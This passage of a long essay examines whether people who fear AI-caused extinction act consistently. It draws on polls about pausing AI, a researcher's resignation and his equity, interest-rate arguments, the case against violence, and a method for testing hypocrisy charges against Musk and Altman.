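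The average answers suggest that many people had reasons other than extinction risk for supporting a ban on AI smarter than humans. On average, respondents slightly disagreed that AI was likely to kill everyone (3.86), but they leaned towards supporting each of the three bans (more than 4.6).

### What AI experts want

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he emailed. He asked when "we should build AGI", which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The choices were never, "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and as fast as possible.

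The experts' preferred timing for AGI was strongly related to how seriously they took the risk. Those who wanted AGI soon or as fast as possible tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. Field also asked the experts how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. The average was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI "soon" and 1.8 among those who wanted it never to be built.

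The safety researchers were the most worried group, and by a wide margin the least inclined to call the risks overstated. Yet most of them chose "eventually, but not soon" over "never". This fits the policies that believers support in public, most of which would delay superintelligence or attach conditions to it. The evidence is weak, though, because the sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship programme. Field also did not ask who should do the delaying, so an expert who answered "not soon" might favour a treaty, a law or just more caution by companies.

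Most of the experts, 77%, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% also agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since someone can take a 2% risk seriously and still think that people who say 50% are exaggerating. Researchers therefore can't identify the people who expect disaster by asking who is "concerned".

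AI Impacts surveyed a much larger group of researchers in 2023. They broadly agreed that society should give more priority to research on reducing AI's risks, but were divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, so support for safety research doesn't depend on thinking that disaster is likely.

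### Wanting restrictions without fearing extinction

National polls seldom show how the same people answered questions about extinction risk and policy, but the totals can still limit how much the two groups overlap. Roussel and colleagues cite two American figures from 2023. In a YouGov poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction, while about 60% of Americans supported the six-month pause that the open letter had called for. The figures may come from different samples, but if the samples were comparable, at least 17% of the public supported the pause without being concerned about extinction. That is more than a quarter of the pause's supporters, and the true share was probably higher, since this estimate assumes that every concerned person supported the pause.

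The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a survey of 2,545 adults by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos from 9 to 13 October 2026. A third saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction, and two-thirds said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

| | See a high risk of extinction | Say government regulates too little | Smallest possible share of the second group who don't see a high risk |
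|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40% | 80% | 50% |
| Independents | 34% | 66% | 48% |
| Republicans | 24% | 54% | 56% |

The last column is approximate because Ipsos asked some questions of only half the sample. Support for regulation is higher in the parties where fear is higher, which fits what Bullock and colleagues found. But differences between parties don't show that the fearful people within each party are the ones who want regulation. Democrats, for example, might favour regulating AI for the same reasons they favour regulating banks.

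Respondents had many other reasons to want rules. Far more of them saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%) than of AI causing extinction. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that worries about jobs were strongest among people who wanted restrictions.

People can therefore support a pause or stricter rules without believing that AI poses an extinction risk. A politician who wins a vote for a pause may have a mandate to protect jobs, and the coalition behind the pause could split if a company offered displaced workers generous compensation and kept training its models.

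### Fearing extinction without wanting to stop

People can also fear that AI threatens human survival without wanting to halt its development. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. When asked what AI companies in the United States should do, only 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down.

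So at least 43% of the public were concerned about human survival but did not choose to stop. Even among the very concerned, at least a fifth did not choose to stop. Milder measures had much more support. 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and this must include at least 44% of the people who were not concerned about survival.

A CBS News poll found a similar preference for slowing AI over stopping it, and very few respondents wanted to stop it completely. Respondents' reasons included competition with China and the hope of scientific breakthroughs. These are everyday versions of the objections that rivals would carry on despite a shutdown (line 4) and that the lost benefits would be too great (line 5).

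People who told Quinnipiac they were "concerned" may not think the risk is high, since someone could be very concerned about a 1% risk. The poll's question about companies covered only American ones. Someone who wanted a worldwide treaty but feared that an American halt would put China ahead had no obvious answer, and may have chosen "slow down" as the closest option.

Support varies widely with the wording. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported a poll in the week after the sponsors announced the bill. The 68% is more than twice the share that chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll three weeks later, although the bill contains both a pause and a permanent ban. Few voters can have read the bill, so their answers must have depended heavily on the pollster's description. They also judged the bill on its own, whereas Quinnipiac offered a milder option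 beside the strict one. Many people who would accept a pause may prefer a slowdown when offered both.

Other polls from that autumn fall in between. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults completed on 20 September, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In an AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Together these polls are good evidence that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but poor evidence that a majority would choose a halt over a slowdown.

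### When beliefs change

A correlation between fear of AI and support for stricter policy doesn't show that the fear causes the support. Someone who already dislikes AI companies may want to restrict them and, for that reason, be more willing to believe their products are dangerous. To test for causation, researchers could change people's beliefs about the danger and see whether their policy preferences change too.

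*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports how an audience's views changed at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke about his book with Yudkowsky, then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after, and could match the answers of 89 people. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Agreement with the 2023 extinction statement, which the survey quoted word for word, rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

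The audience had chosen to hear a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so the results don't represent other groups. A bigger limitation is that the survey didn't ask about any policy, and the 2023 statement doesn't name one. People can also agree with the statement without much fear of extinction. In a YouGov poll of July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with it, far more than the 43% who were concerned about extinction that year. One more question, such as whether governments should halt the training of stronger models, would have let the Harvard survey directly test the link between belief and policy preference.

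Field ran a similar experiment with experts, giving them short readings on AI and then asking about their beliefs again. Their views barely changed, so the experiment couldn't have shown how a change in belief affects policy preferences.

National trends offer weak evidence that fear of extinction has added less to public support for restraint than one might expect. Concern about survival seems to have grown a lot, from 43% in a 2023 YouGov poll to 73% in a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, while support for restraint was already a majority view in 2023 and is not clearly higher now. But I wouldn't put much weight on this, because the questions differ so much and "could potentially threaten human survival" is much easier to agree with.

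### What believers conclude and what they should conclude

The surveys count against the claim that everyone who fears extinction wants AI stopped. They also weaken a common explanation for why the heads of AI companies don't stop, which is that only people who profit from AI could fear extinction and not want AI stopped. Many Americans with no stake in an AI company are very concerned about human survival but prefer slowing AI to stopping it.

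A critic can reply that these people are inconsistent too, and no poll could refute that, because polls can't show whether the premises linking belief in extinction risk to a policy are true. Every believer might want a shutdown because they have all overlooked what rivals would do, or none might want one because they have all failed to face what their belief requires.

Surveys could still help by asking about the beliefs behind people's policy preferences. A pollster who asked Ruth and Omar only about one company's exit would miss their support for a treaty. To understand views like theirs, the pollster would need to ask how likely they think extinction is and by when, whether they would support a halt by one company, by one country, and by all countries under inspection, and how much they think each halt would change the risk. Someone who opposes a verified worldwide halt despite thinking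 it would greatly reduce the risk with few drawbacks would need to explain why, but a poll alone would not show that someone who opposes the halt and expects it to fail is being inconsistent.

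## What the belief asks of individuals

A person who fears extinction from AI has to decide where to work, what to do with their money and how far they may go to stop other people, as well as which policies to support. Some critics say that a true believer would quit an AI company, spend their savings or even approve of violence. Getting from the belief to these demands takes different premises from those needed to justify a shutdown, partly because one employee or saver has far less influence over the risk than a government.

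### George the chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, a 1973 book written with J. J. C. Smart. In his example, George has a new doctorate in chemistry, poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George objects to such weapons, but the colleague answers that the research will go on anyway, and that if George refuses, the post will go to someone with no scruples who will speed up the work.

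If only results count, George should accept, since his family gets an income and the weapons arrive later. Williams doubted that this was the right answer, because he thought people are specially responsible for what they do themselves, as distinct from what they fail to stop others doing. On his view, a theory attacks George's integrity if it requires him to set aside his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful.

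An AI researcher might think that resigning wouldn't change the risk of extinction, and still resign because they don't want to help build something that could kill everyone. They aren't overlooking that someone else could replace them, because their reason for leaving doesn't depend on lowering the risk.

Williams did not think this kind of reason is always decisive. In a companion example, soldiers will shoot twenty captives unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams supposed that Jim probably should shoot the one. So an employee who really could make extinction less likely by staying has a strong reason to stay, even if the work troubles them.

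AI researchers also differ from George in a way that makes staying easier. He thinks the weapons are bad even if they work as intended, while most AI researchers hope to build something good and fear that it will go wrong.

### What one employee changes

Ruth thought that one company's exit would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and Omar thought it would raise the risk by 0.5. Suppose the company has 1,000 researchers who contribute equally, and the world has eight billion people. One researcher's work then causes 8,000 deaths on average if Ruth is right, and prevents 40,000 if Omar is. If the company could hire a replacement who did 90% as much, the figures would fall to 800 and 4,000.

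These numbers are crude, but even if the smallest is right, salary seems like a poor reason for either choice. They also mean that a researcher has to judge whether their employer makes the world safer.

How much a researcher contributes to the risk depends largely on what they work on. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a former colleague describes that job as "building the brain", which someone else then trains to behave. A friend had urged Coxon to move out of pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed, assuming that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary. Someone who shares the friend's worry could change teams without changing employers.

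The case for staying at an AI company is strongest for people who do safety work there or have a say in what it releases. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns, and they could not have done that from outside. Christiano, who thinks the chance of an AI takeover could be as high as 50%, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its committee that governs safety practices across OpenAI. If everyone who shares his fears refused such positions, people who don't share them would make the decisions.

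But safety work can also speed a company up. A method that makes a model more reliable makes it easier to sell, and a respected safety team may help a company recruit for its other teams. Employees who stay to influence the company also have pay and friendships to lose by leaving, so they may keep finding reasons to wait. They could guard against this by writing down what would make them resign and checking every few months whether they have changed any important decisions.

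People can also do safety work outside the AI companies. Joe Benton, for example, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 but stayed in the field by joining METR.

### Whether Coxon was right to leave

Coxon's resignation had far more effect than the loss of one pretraining researcher would have had by itself. Within days, the heads of several rival companies said that development should slow down, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed many people, so Coxon doesn't deserve all the credit, but he could hardly have had this effect by staying and complaining internally.

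In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) complained that the researcher gave the public nothing to act on: no evidence of specific negligence, no project to shut down and no proposed law. The complaint about evidence is fair. But in his thread, as translated in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*, the researcher called for companies to coordinate and said that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable.

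Coxon was more specific in a public conversation with the political scientist Rob Reich at Stanford on 9 November. He wanted governments to limit training to 5% of the computing power used for AI, with an international body monitoring chips to enforce the limit, according to *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026). He thought organising nationally would do more than protesting against companies.

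He also said that the companies claim to support slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of employees. If he is right, employees have some power because they can threaten to leave, and they would have more if they made the threat together. A hundred researchers who said they would resign unless their company accepted outside inspection might achieve more than a hundred who resigned separately, because the company could keep them by agreeing.

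Yet Coxon doubts that he made the right choice. At Stanford, according to NDTV, he said nobody had convinced him he wouldn't have more impact "by staying and doing safety research". He did not rule out going back. He also felt he was still "shouting into the wind", even though his post had spread widely.

He doubts whether resigning did more good than taking a safety job would have. He could have been right to stop working on pretraining but wrong to leave Anthropic. The publicity he received makes the comparison harder for anyone who wants to follow him, because the tenth researcher to resign with a warning will probably get much less attention.

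Coxon doesn't seem to think working at these companies is wrong in itself. When Reich asked what career advice he would give students, he said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic before AI took over the research. Someone who had resigned for George's reasons probably wouldn't recommend the job to a student.

### The shares he gave up and the shares he kept

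News reports gave different impressions of what the resignation cost him. According to the headline of Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he "gave up his equity", while NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* described him as walking away from a potentially significant payoff. He told Mills that he left Anthropic after four months, and that employees have to stay for six before any stock vests (becomes theirs). He therefore gave up the prospect of Anthropic shares but never owned any.

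It was still a real sacrifice. His first shares would have vested in early November, and Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November at a valuation of nearly $1.5 trillion, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). But he kept his shares in OpenAI, which he had also accused of gambling with everyone's lives. He has not said how many he owns or what they are worth.

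Reich asked Coxon about this at Stanford. Coxon replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money". Reich said that he could take the moral high ground by giving the shares up. Coxon conceded the point, but said he would donate the money only if he thought doing so would change anything. When Reich pressed him again, Coxon suggested that Reich could stop asking, then admitted this was a dodge.

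Coxon conflates giving up his shares with spending the proceeds when he claims that a donation would change nothing. Giving up the shares would have almost no effect on OpenAI, which had already issued them as pay and gets no new money if he keeps them. But the proceeds could make a difference if spent well. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which helped to investigate OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. If Coxon's holding were worth $1 million, it would add nearly 3% to that. For someone who thinks the next year or two are critical, money that pays for research or campaigning now should be worth much more than money in old age.

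He may also have had an easy way to do it. The journalist Hayden Field (2025) reported in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* that the company had begun to let current and former employees donate eligible shares.

Coxon seems to have changed his mind quickly. On 19 November, ten days after the Stanford event, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity. Accounts that end with the Stanford exchange are therefore out of date, though the pledge does not show that he has made the donation.

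Donating shares reduces an owner's personal stake in a company but can create a new conflict of interest. Anthropic's seven founders have promised 80% of their shares to charity, a gift worth more than $100 billion when the company listed. If much of that goes to AI safety groups, the people best placed to criticise the AI companies will depend on those companies' share prices.

### Spending the savings

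The financial version of the charge is that people who expect to die soon should withdraw their pension savings, and that people who know something other investors don't should bet on it.

For most believers, the first demand, to spend their savings now, rests on bad arithmetic. Someone who accepts a 10% risk over the next decade still has a 90% chance of needing money afterwards. Americans of about 60 face about the same risk of dying from ordinary causes over ten years, and few of them spend everything at once. At a 70% risk within three years, spending more now makes much better sense, but someone who spent everything would still have a 30% chance of a long and poor old age. Spending savings on holidays also doesn't make extinction less likely, so a believer who keeps a pension may be imprudent but isn't failing to protect anyone, unless the money could have helped to lower the risk.

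#### What interest rates would do

Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish applied a similar idea to the whole economy in the January 2023 essay *AGI and the EMH*. The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, holds that prices already reflect what investors know. They argued that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should be high if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

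People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead in ten years have less reason to save too. In both cases lenders become scarcer and borrowers more eager, so the interest rate rises. A standard formula puts this as

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

where r is the real interest rate and ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later. The other symbols come from Jones's model: δ is the extinction risk, g is growth in consumption and γ is the curvature of utility. Strictly, δ is a continuous rate, which for high risks is larger than the chance of extinction in a given year. A 70% risk over three years means a δ of about 40% but a yearly probability of about 33%. The table assumes that ρ is 1% and γ is 1.

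| What investors expect | δ | g | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth and no extinction risk | 0 | 2% | 3% |
| Ordinary growth and a 10% risk over ten years | About 1% | 2% | About 4% |
| Ordinary growth and a 70% risk over three years | About 40% | 2% | About 43% |
| Growth of 10% a year and no extinction risk | 0 | 10% | 11% |

Halperin and his co-authors concluded that long-term rates in 2023 were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome within about 30 years.

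The argument is good evidence against the idea that markets expected explosive growth or near-certain doom. It is much weaker evidence about a 10% risk over ten years, which would raise rates by only about one percentage point. Government borrowing or a change in inflation policy could easily hide an effect of that size. Some fears about AI would also push rates down by leading people to save more. Workers may save more if they expect to lose their jobs to machines, and so may people who think that only those who already own assets will do well afterwards.

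We can learn even less about extinction risk from share prices. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed at $91.88 on 27 November. Someone could buy at that price while believing there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, because every other investment would become worthless in that case too. The risk is a reason to invest less in total, but not a reason to prefer a supermarket's shares to Anthropic's.

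#### Betting on the end of the world

Halperin and his co-authors pointed out that anyone who thinks the market is wrong can bet on rising interest rates, for instance by borrowing long-term at a fixed rate. But the bet pays off only if other investors come to share the fear while there is still time to enjoy the profit. If rates stay low until everyone dies, a believer who was right still gains only what they borrowed and spent.

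A direct bet on extinction has the same problem more acutely, because a believer who wins cannot collect, so the sceptic has to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year after inflation, to be repaid only if the world survives. A believer who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no use for such a bet, and one who doesn't want to spend more before 2030 gains little from either. Refusing to bet on extinction is therefore weak evidence that someone doesn't believe in the risk.

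### The claim that the belief would justify violence

Some critics argue that if AI developers are about to kill everyone, violence against them would be a kind of self-defence, so anyone who believes in the risk should approve of it. Since such violence is plainly wrong, these critics conclude that the belief must be false. This is a reductio ad absurdum, which rejects a claim because it leads to a conclusion nobody should accept.

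People who campaign against AI development have publicly rejected the conclusion that their beliefs justify violence by individuals. Yudkowsky has repeatedly argued against such violence. PauseAI requires its protests to be peaceful, and Stop AI, whose members have barricaded OpenAI's premises, describes itself as non-violent. The reductio succeeds only if their beliefs commit them to that conclusion anyway, and showing this requires several doubtful premises.

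#### Whether it would lower the risk

The belief could justify violence only if violence made extinction less likely, and it would probably do the opposite. Several companies in more than one country are building frontier models, and many people know how to do it, so attacking one company would probably not stop development. An attack would turn the public against people who want a slowdown, and give companies a reason to become more secretive when inspectors need them to be more open. It would also damage the cooperation between governments that a treaty requires. If violence does raise the risk of extinction, the severity of that outcome strengthens the case against violence.

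Lawful action also has more to offer than violence. *AI #195*, which mentioned Coxon's pledge, also listed a protest at Anthropic, jobs with members of Congress and lawsuits against the companies. A person who thinks these are too slow would still have to show that violence would lower the risk faster, not just that it feels more proportionate to the danger.

#### Confidence is not a warrant

The argument would also let people use force on the basis of their own forecasts. Informed people's estimates of the risk range from about 1% to more than 50%, so at least some must be badly wrong. If everyone could do this, whoever was most alarmed would decide whether force was used.

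If each of 100 frightened people has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that violence is justified, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 1,000 people, it is over 99.9%. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often. The remedy is for each person to defer to a decision the group makes together.

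If the risk of extinction justified using force, the same reasoning would be open to people who want superintelligence sooner. Someone who thinks it would cure ageing could say that each day of delay leads to 170,000 deaths, and claim the same right to use force against the people causing the delay. Hardly anyone who argues from extinction risk would accept that claim.

#### Moral limits when the stakes are high

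Many people think that killing or injuring someone is wrong even when it would bring about a better result. By Williams's distinction, a person who attacks a researcher is responsible for that attack in a way that they are not responsible for everything they fail to prevent. Self-defence is an exception, but most legal systems allow it only against an attack that is happening or about to happen, and only when nothing milder would work. An engineer who trains a model that might contribute to a later disaster is not an attacker in this sense.

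A critic can reply that a moral limit seems absurd if it holds even when everyone's life is at stake, and some philosophers agree that a limit should give way to prevent a large enough catastrophe. But they have in mind cases like Jim's, where the person knows what will happen and knows that the act will prevent it. A private attacker has only a disputed forecast and no credible way to stop AI development, so even this view does not support an attack.

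#### Force by states

Yudkowsky proposes that states destroy rogue data centres by airstrike to uphold a treaty, as they use force to uphold many other rules. Critics sometimes cite this as proof that he already accepts political violence, but accepting force by states is quite different from accepting private attacks. Governments would debate the treaty and publish its limits, inspectors would look for violations, and an operator could avoid force by complying. The officials who ordered a strike would answer to their own governments and to other states. None of these constraints applies to an individual attacker, and nobody can negotiate with them or vote them out.

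Enforcing the treaty with an airstrike can be lawful and still be wrong. A strike could kill technicians and guards or start a war, and Yudkowsky has to defend those consequences separately. Striking a country that never signed the treaty is also harder for him to justify. The United Nations Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority, so an agreement among other countries would not by itself make such a strike legal.

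## How to test a charge of inconsistency

Whether Dario Amodei's warnings of civilisational doom conflict with Anthropic's sale of AI models depends on what else he believes. In the week after the company's stock market listing, Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, called its hypocrisy "staggering" because it "aggressively builds and sells frontier models" despite Amodei's warnings. Plenty of people react the same way, but Wilcox doesn't ask what Amodei's other beliefs are.

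### Five different charges

People use "inconsistent" for at least five complaints, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Charge | What would prove it | What people often offer instead |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory statements | Two claims from about the same time that cannot both be true, read as the speaker meant them | Two vague remarks that differ in tone |
| Conduct at odds with belief | Stated beliefs and aims that together give a decisive reason against the conduct | The belief and the conduct alone |
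| A change of view | Signs that the speaker hid or denied the change, or gave a reason that does not explain it | Quotations from different years |
| Different messages to different audiences | Records of the speaker telling one audience what they denied to another | A difference of emphasis |
| Asking of others what one does not do | A demand that already applies to the speaker, who does not meet it | A call for a rule that would bind everyone, the speaker included |

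Someone who gives a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and a 5% chance of extinction ever has contradicted themselves. Real cases are rarely so clear. In September 2025 Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. A year later the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares complains that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he called the chance of things going wrong "not all that high". The two remarks are compatible if Amodei doesn't consider 25% high, if he had different outcomes in mind, or if he had become more optimistic. The same month Cooper asked his question, Representative Ro Khanna asked Amodei to state his P(doom) (The Tribune, *It doesn't go nearly far enough*, 2026). A number with a defined outcome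 and a time limit would make a charge of inconsistency much easier to test.

The charge that someone tells different audiences different things is harder to prove, because half of the evidence is usually private. Jacob Coxon said that AI executives sound calmer in the press than they do among colleagues. Samuel Marks's remark that senior staff worry more than junior ones gives this some support, but emails or several more witnesses would be far better evidence. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026), Amodei says his public messages have been about equally balanced between risks and benefits. An executive can tell investors about cures and senators about disasters without deceiving either, as long as he would admit to each what he told the other.

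### The procedure

A fair test has five steps:

1. State the belief as the person stated it, including the outcome, the time limit and any conditions.
2. List the connecting premises on which the conduct would make sense.
3. Ask whether the person has asserted those premises, ideally before anyone accused them.
4. Ask whether the premises were plausible given what people knew at the time.
5. Ask whether the person follows them when doing so is costly.

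The charge succeeds only if no set of premises gets through.

The fifth step usually settles whether the charge holds, because a premise has consequences besides the one it was brought in to justify. Suppose a company head accepts a 10% risk of extinction but keeps training models because, she says, her rivals are more careless. Then she should also spend more on safety than they do and support a law that would restrain them all. If she cuts the safety budget and lobbies against the law, her actions conflict with the premise, and she can't use it to answer the charge.

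The third step needs some tolerance. Nobody spells out every assumption, so a person's silence about a premise is only weak evidence that they don't hold it, while a denial is much stronger evidence. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the journalist Jasmine Sun's view that Amodei thinks human survival depends on his company building superintelligence before less responsible competitors do. That belief would explain much of what Anthropic does, but Amodei wrote in November that his "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. His defenders therefore can't rely on that premise, and a critic who attributes it to him has to show that he doesn't mean what he wrote.

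An implausible premise normally makes a person mistaken rather than inconsistent. It becomes suspicious when it also suits the person's position and they don't apply it to anything else.

### Cohen's rich egalitarians

The philosopher G. A. Cohen examined a similar charge in his 2000 book *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* He considered wealthy people who believe that society should be equal but keep their money while society is unequal. Some of them admit that they fall short of their beliefs because they are too selfish to give the money away. Cohen was more puzzled by those who think they are justified in keeping it.

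One of their excuses is that a private gift is too small to make society more equal. Cohen answered that the gift still makes the people who receive it better off. Another excuse is that equality is the government's job, but that doesn't obviously excuse a rich person when the government isn't doing it. Cohen also considered the excuse that giving alone is harder than paying a tax along with everyone else, since a lone giver falls behind friends and colleagues.

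AI developers make similar excuses. They say that one company's exit would change nothing, that governments should impose a halt, and that a company loses more by stopping alone than by stopping together with others. Their position is stronger in one way, because a gift helps its recipient whatever other rich people do, but a company's exit helps nobody if Omar is right about careless rivals. It is weaker in another way, because a rich egalitarian who keeps an inheritance fails to reduce an inequality that somebody else created, whereas a developer who trains the next frontier model may be adding to the danger.

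### Truth, blame and sincerity

Showing that someone is inconsistent about AI risk doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. A doctor who smokes is still right that smoking causes lung cancer, and the probability of extinction would be the same even if every AI executive were a hypocrite.

Hypocrisy does affect whom a person may blame. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), Cohen pointed out that people can silence a critic without denying the accusation, by answering "you do it too" or "you helped to bring it about". The second answer can be given to company heads who blame the race for unsafe development after joining it and speeding it up. R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocritical blame is wrong because the hypocrite denies people's equality by demanding that others answer for their faults while exempting himself. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller (2018) concluded that people who are unfairly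 disposed to blame others for what they excuse in themselves forfeit the right to blame. Macalester Bell disagreed in *The Standing to Blame* (2013), because a criticism can be apt and useful whoever makes it.

Even if Wallace is right, the loss of standing is narrow. An executive loses his standing when he condemns a rival for recklessness that he also practises. He keeps it when he says "AI could kill everyone", because he is giving a warning and blaming nobody. He also keeps it when he asks for a law that would bind his own company, because he isn't exempting himself.

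Hypocrisy can also be evidence about sincerity, but only to the extent that sincere and insincere people would behave differently. Suppose half of the executives who warn about extinction mean it, and that 80% of the sincere ones and 95% of the insincere ones would keep building. Learning that one of them keeps building lowers the chance that he is sincere only from 50% to 46%. If 60% of the sincere and 20% of the insincere would hold back a profitable model, learning that he held one back raises the chance from 50% to 75%. These numbers are invented, but they show why continuing to build is such weak evidence of insincerity, and why giving up profit is stronger evidence of sincerity.

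Admitting the fault matters too. In a 2017 set of experiments, Jillian Jordan and colleagues found that people dislike hypocrites mainly because their condemning a practice falsely implies that they don't engage in it. Participants did not think badly of hypocrites who admitted to the practice they condemned.

### Elon Musk: the pause letter and xAI

Musk registered a new AI company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, signed the six-month pause letter published on 22 March, and publicly launched the company as xAI in July. Critics have treated this as an obvious case of inconsistency ever since.

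The charge that Musk broke the letter's terms fails. The terms covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, and only until about September. When xAI released its first model, Grok, in November, the company's own test results put it below GPT-4, so xAI doesn't seem to have trained anything in those months that the letter covered. But a pause for the leaders would have helped a newcomer catch up, and xAI's registration did not come to light until April. This conflict of interest is a good reason to give his signature less weight as a sign of concern, but it isn't an inconsistency, because the same pause could have both served his interests and addressed his fears.

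A better question is whether founding xAI fits Musk's beliefs. In March 2024 he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10% or 20%, and said he thought the likely good outcomes outweighed that risk. He had already stated the premises connecting his beliefs to his decision when he launched the company. He said he would pause the most advanced AI if he could, but a pause did not seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well. He planned to make an AI that was extremely curious, on the theory that it would keep humanity around because people are interesting.

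The premise about the pause was plausible, since no laboratory had paused. The theory about curiosity is poor, because biologists find mice very interesting and their interest does little to benefit the mice.

Musk has acted on his premises in some cases where doing so would burden his own company, but not in others. In August 2024 he backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, including xAI, as one would expect from someone who wants a rule for everyone. But in July 2025 xAI launched Grok 4 without publishing any safety test results, after missing its own May deadline for a finished safety policy. Marks, who works for a competitor, called the launch reckless. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a policy and a report on the model in August. Someone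 who enters a race in order to build more carefully than the others has a decisive reason to take at least the precautions they ordinarily take, which xAI failed to do in the summer of 2025.

One premise does make Musk's position consistent. At the Grok 4 launch he said AI would most likely turn out well, but that even if it did not, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". A person who wants that badly enough can believe in a 20% risk and still build AI. The fault is in his values rather than his logic, because this is a dreadful justification to offer everyone else who bears the risk.

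The popular charge, that Musk signed the letter and then founded xAI, therefore fails. But he is open to the narrower charge that, for at least part of 2025, he did not act on the reason he had given for founding the company. He also had weak standing to blame OpenAI for putting profit ahead of humanity, because he was running a for-profit competitor when he sued it on those grounds in February 2024, though his complaint could still have been correct.

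TechCentral.ie hints at another charge of inconsistency by reporting that Musk and Altman took part in a meeting of G20 technology ministers shortly before Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026. The US government promoted a hands-off approach to regulation at the meeting. Taking part doesn't commit a guest to the host's views, so this is very little evidence that either man is inconsistent.

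### Sam Altman: the 2023 statement and licensing

Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he signed the extinction statement in May 2023. The charge that signing it was inconsistent with continuing to build AI fails, because the statement contains no call for a halt and OpenAI had already published its argument for learning from gradual releases. That argument may be wrong, but it gives him a reason to continue.

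His record on licensing is harder to defend.

| Date | Position |
|---|---|
| 16 May 2023 | Asks the Senate for an agency that would license AI efforts above a certain scale and could take the licence away |
| 22 May 2023 | With two colleagues, proposes an international inspectorate for superintelligence, but no licences or audits below a significant capability threshold |
| 8 May 2025 | Tells the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead |
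| February 2026 | Says in New Delhi that the world urgently needs regulation, and may need a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| 30 November 2026 | With Greg Brockman, asks for common standards for developers |

These statements span more than three years, so they don't amount to a contradiction. The complaint is that he changed his view without a good explanation, but several premises might provide one.

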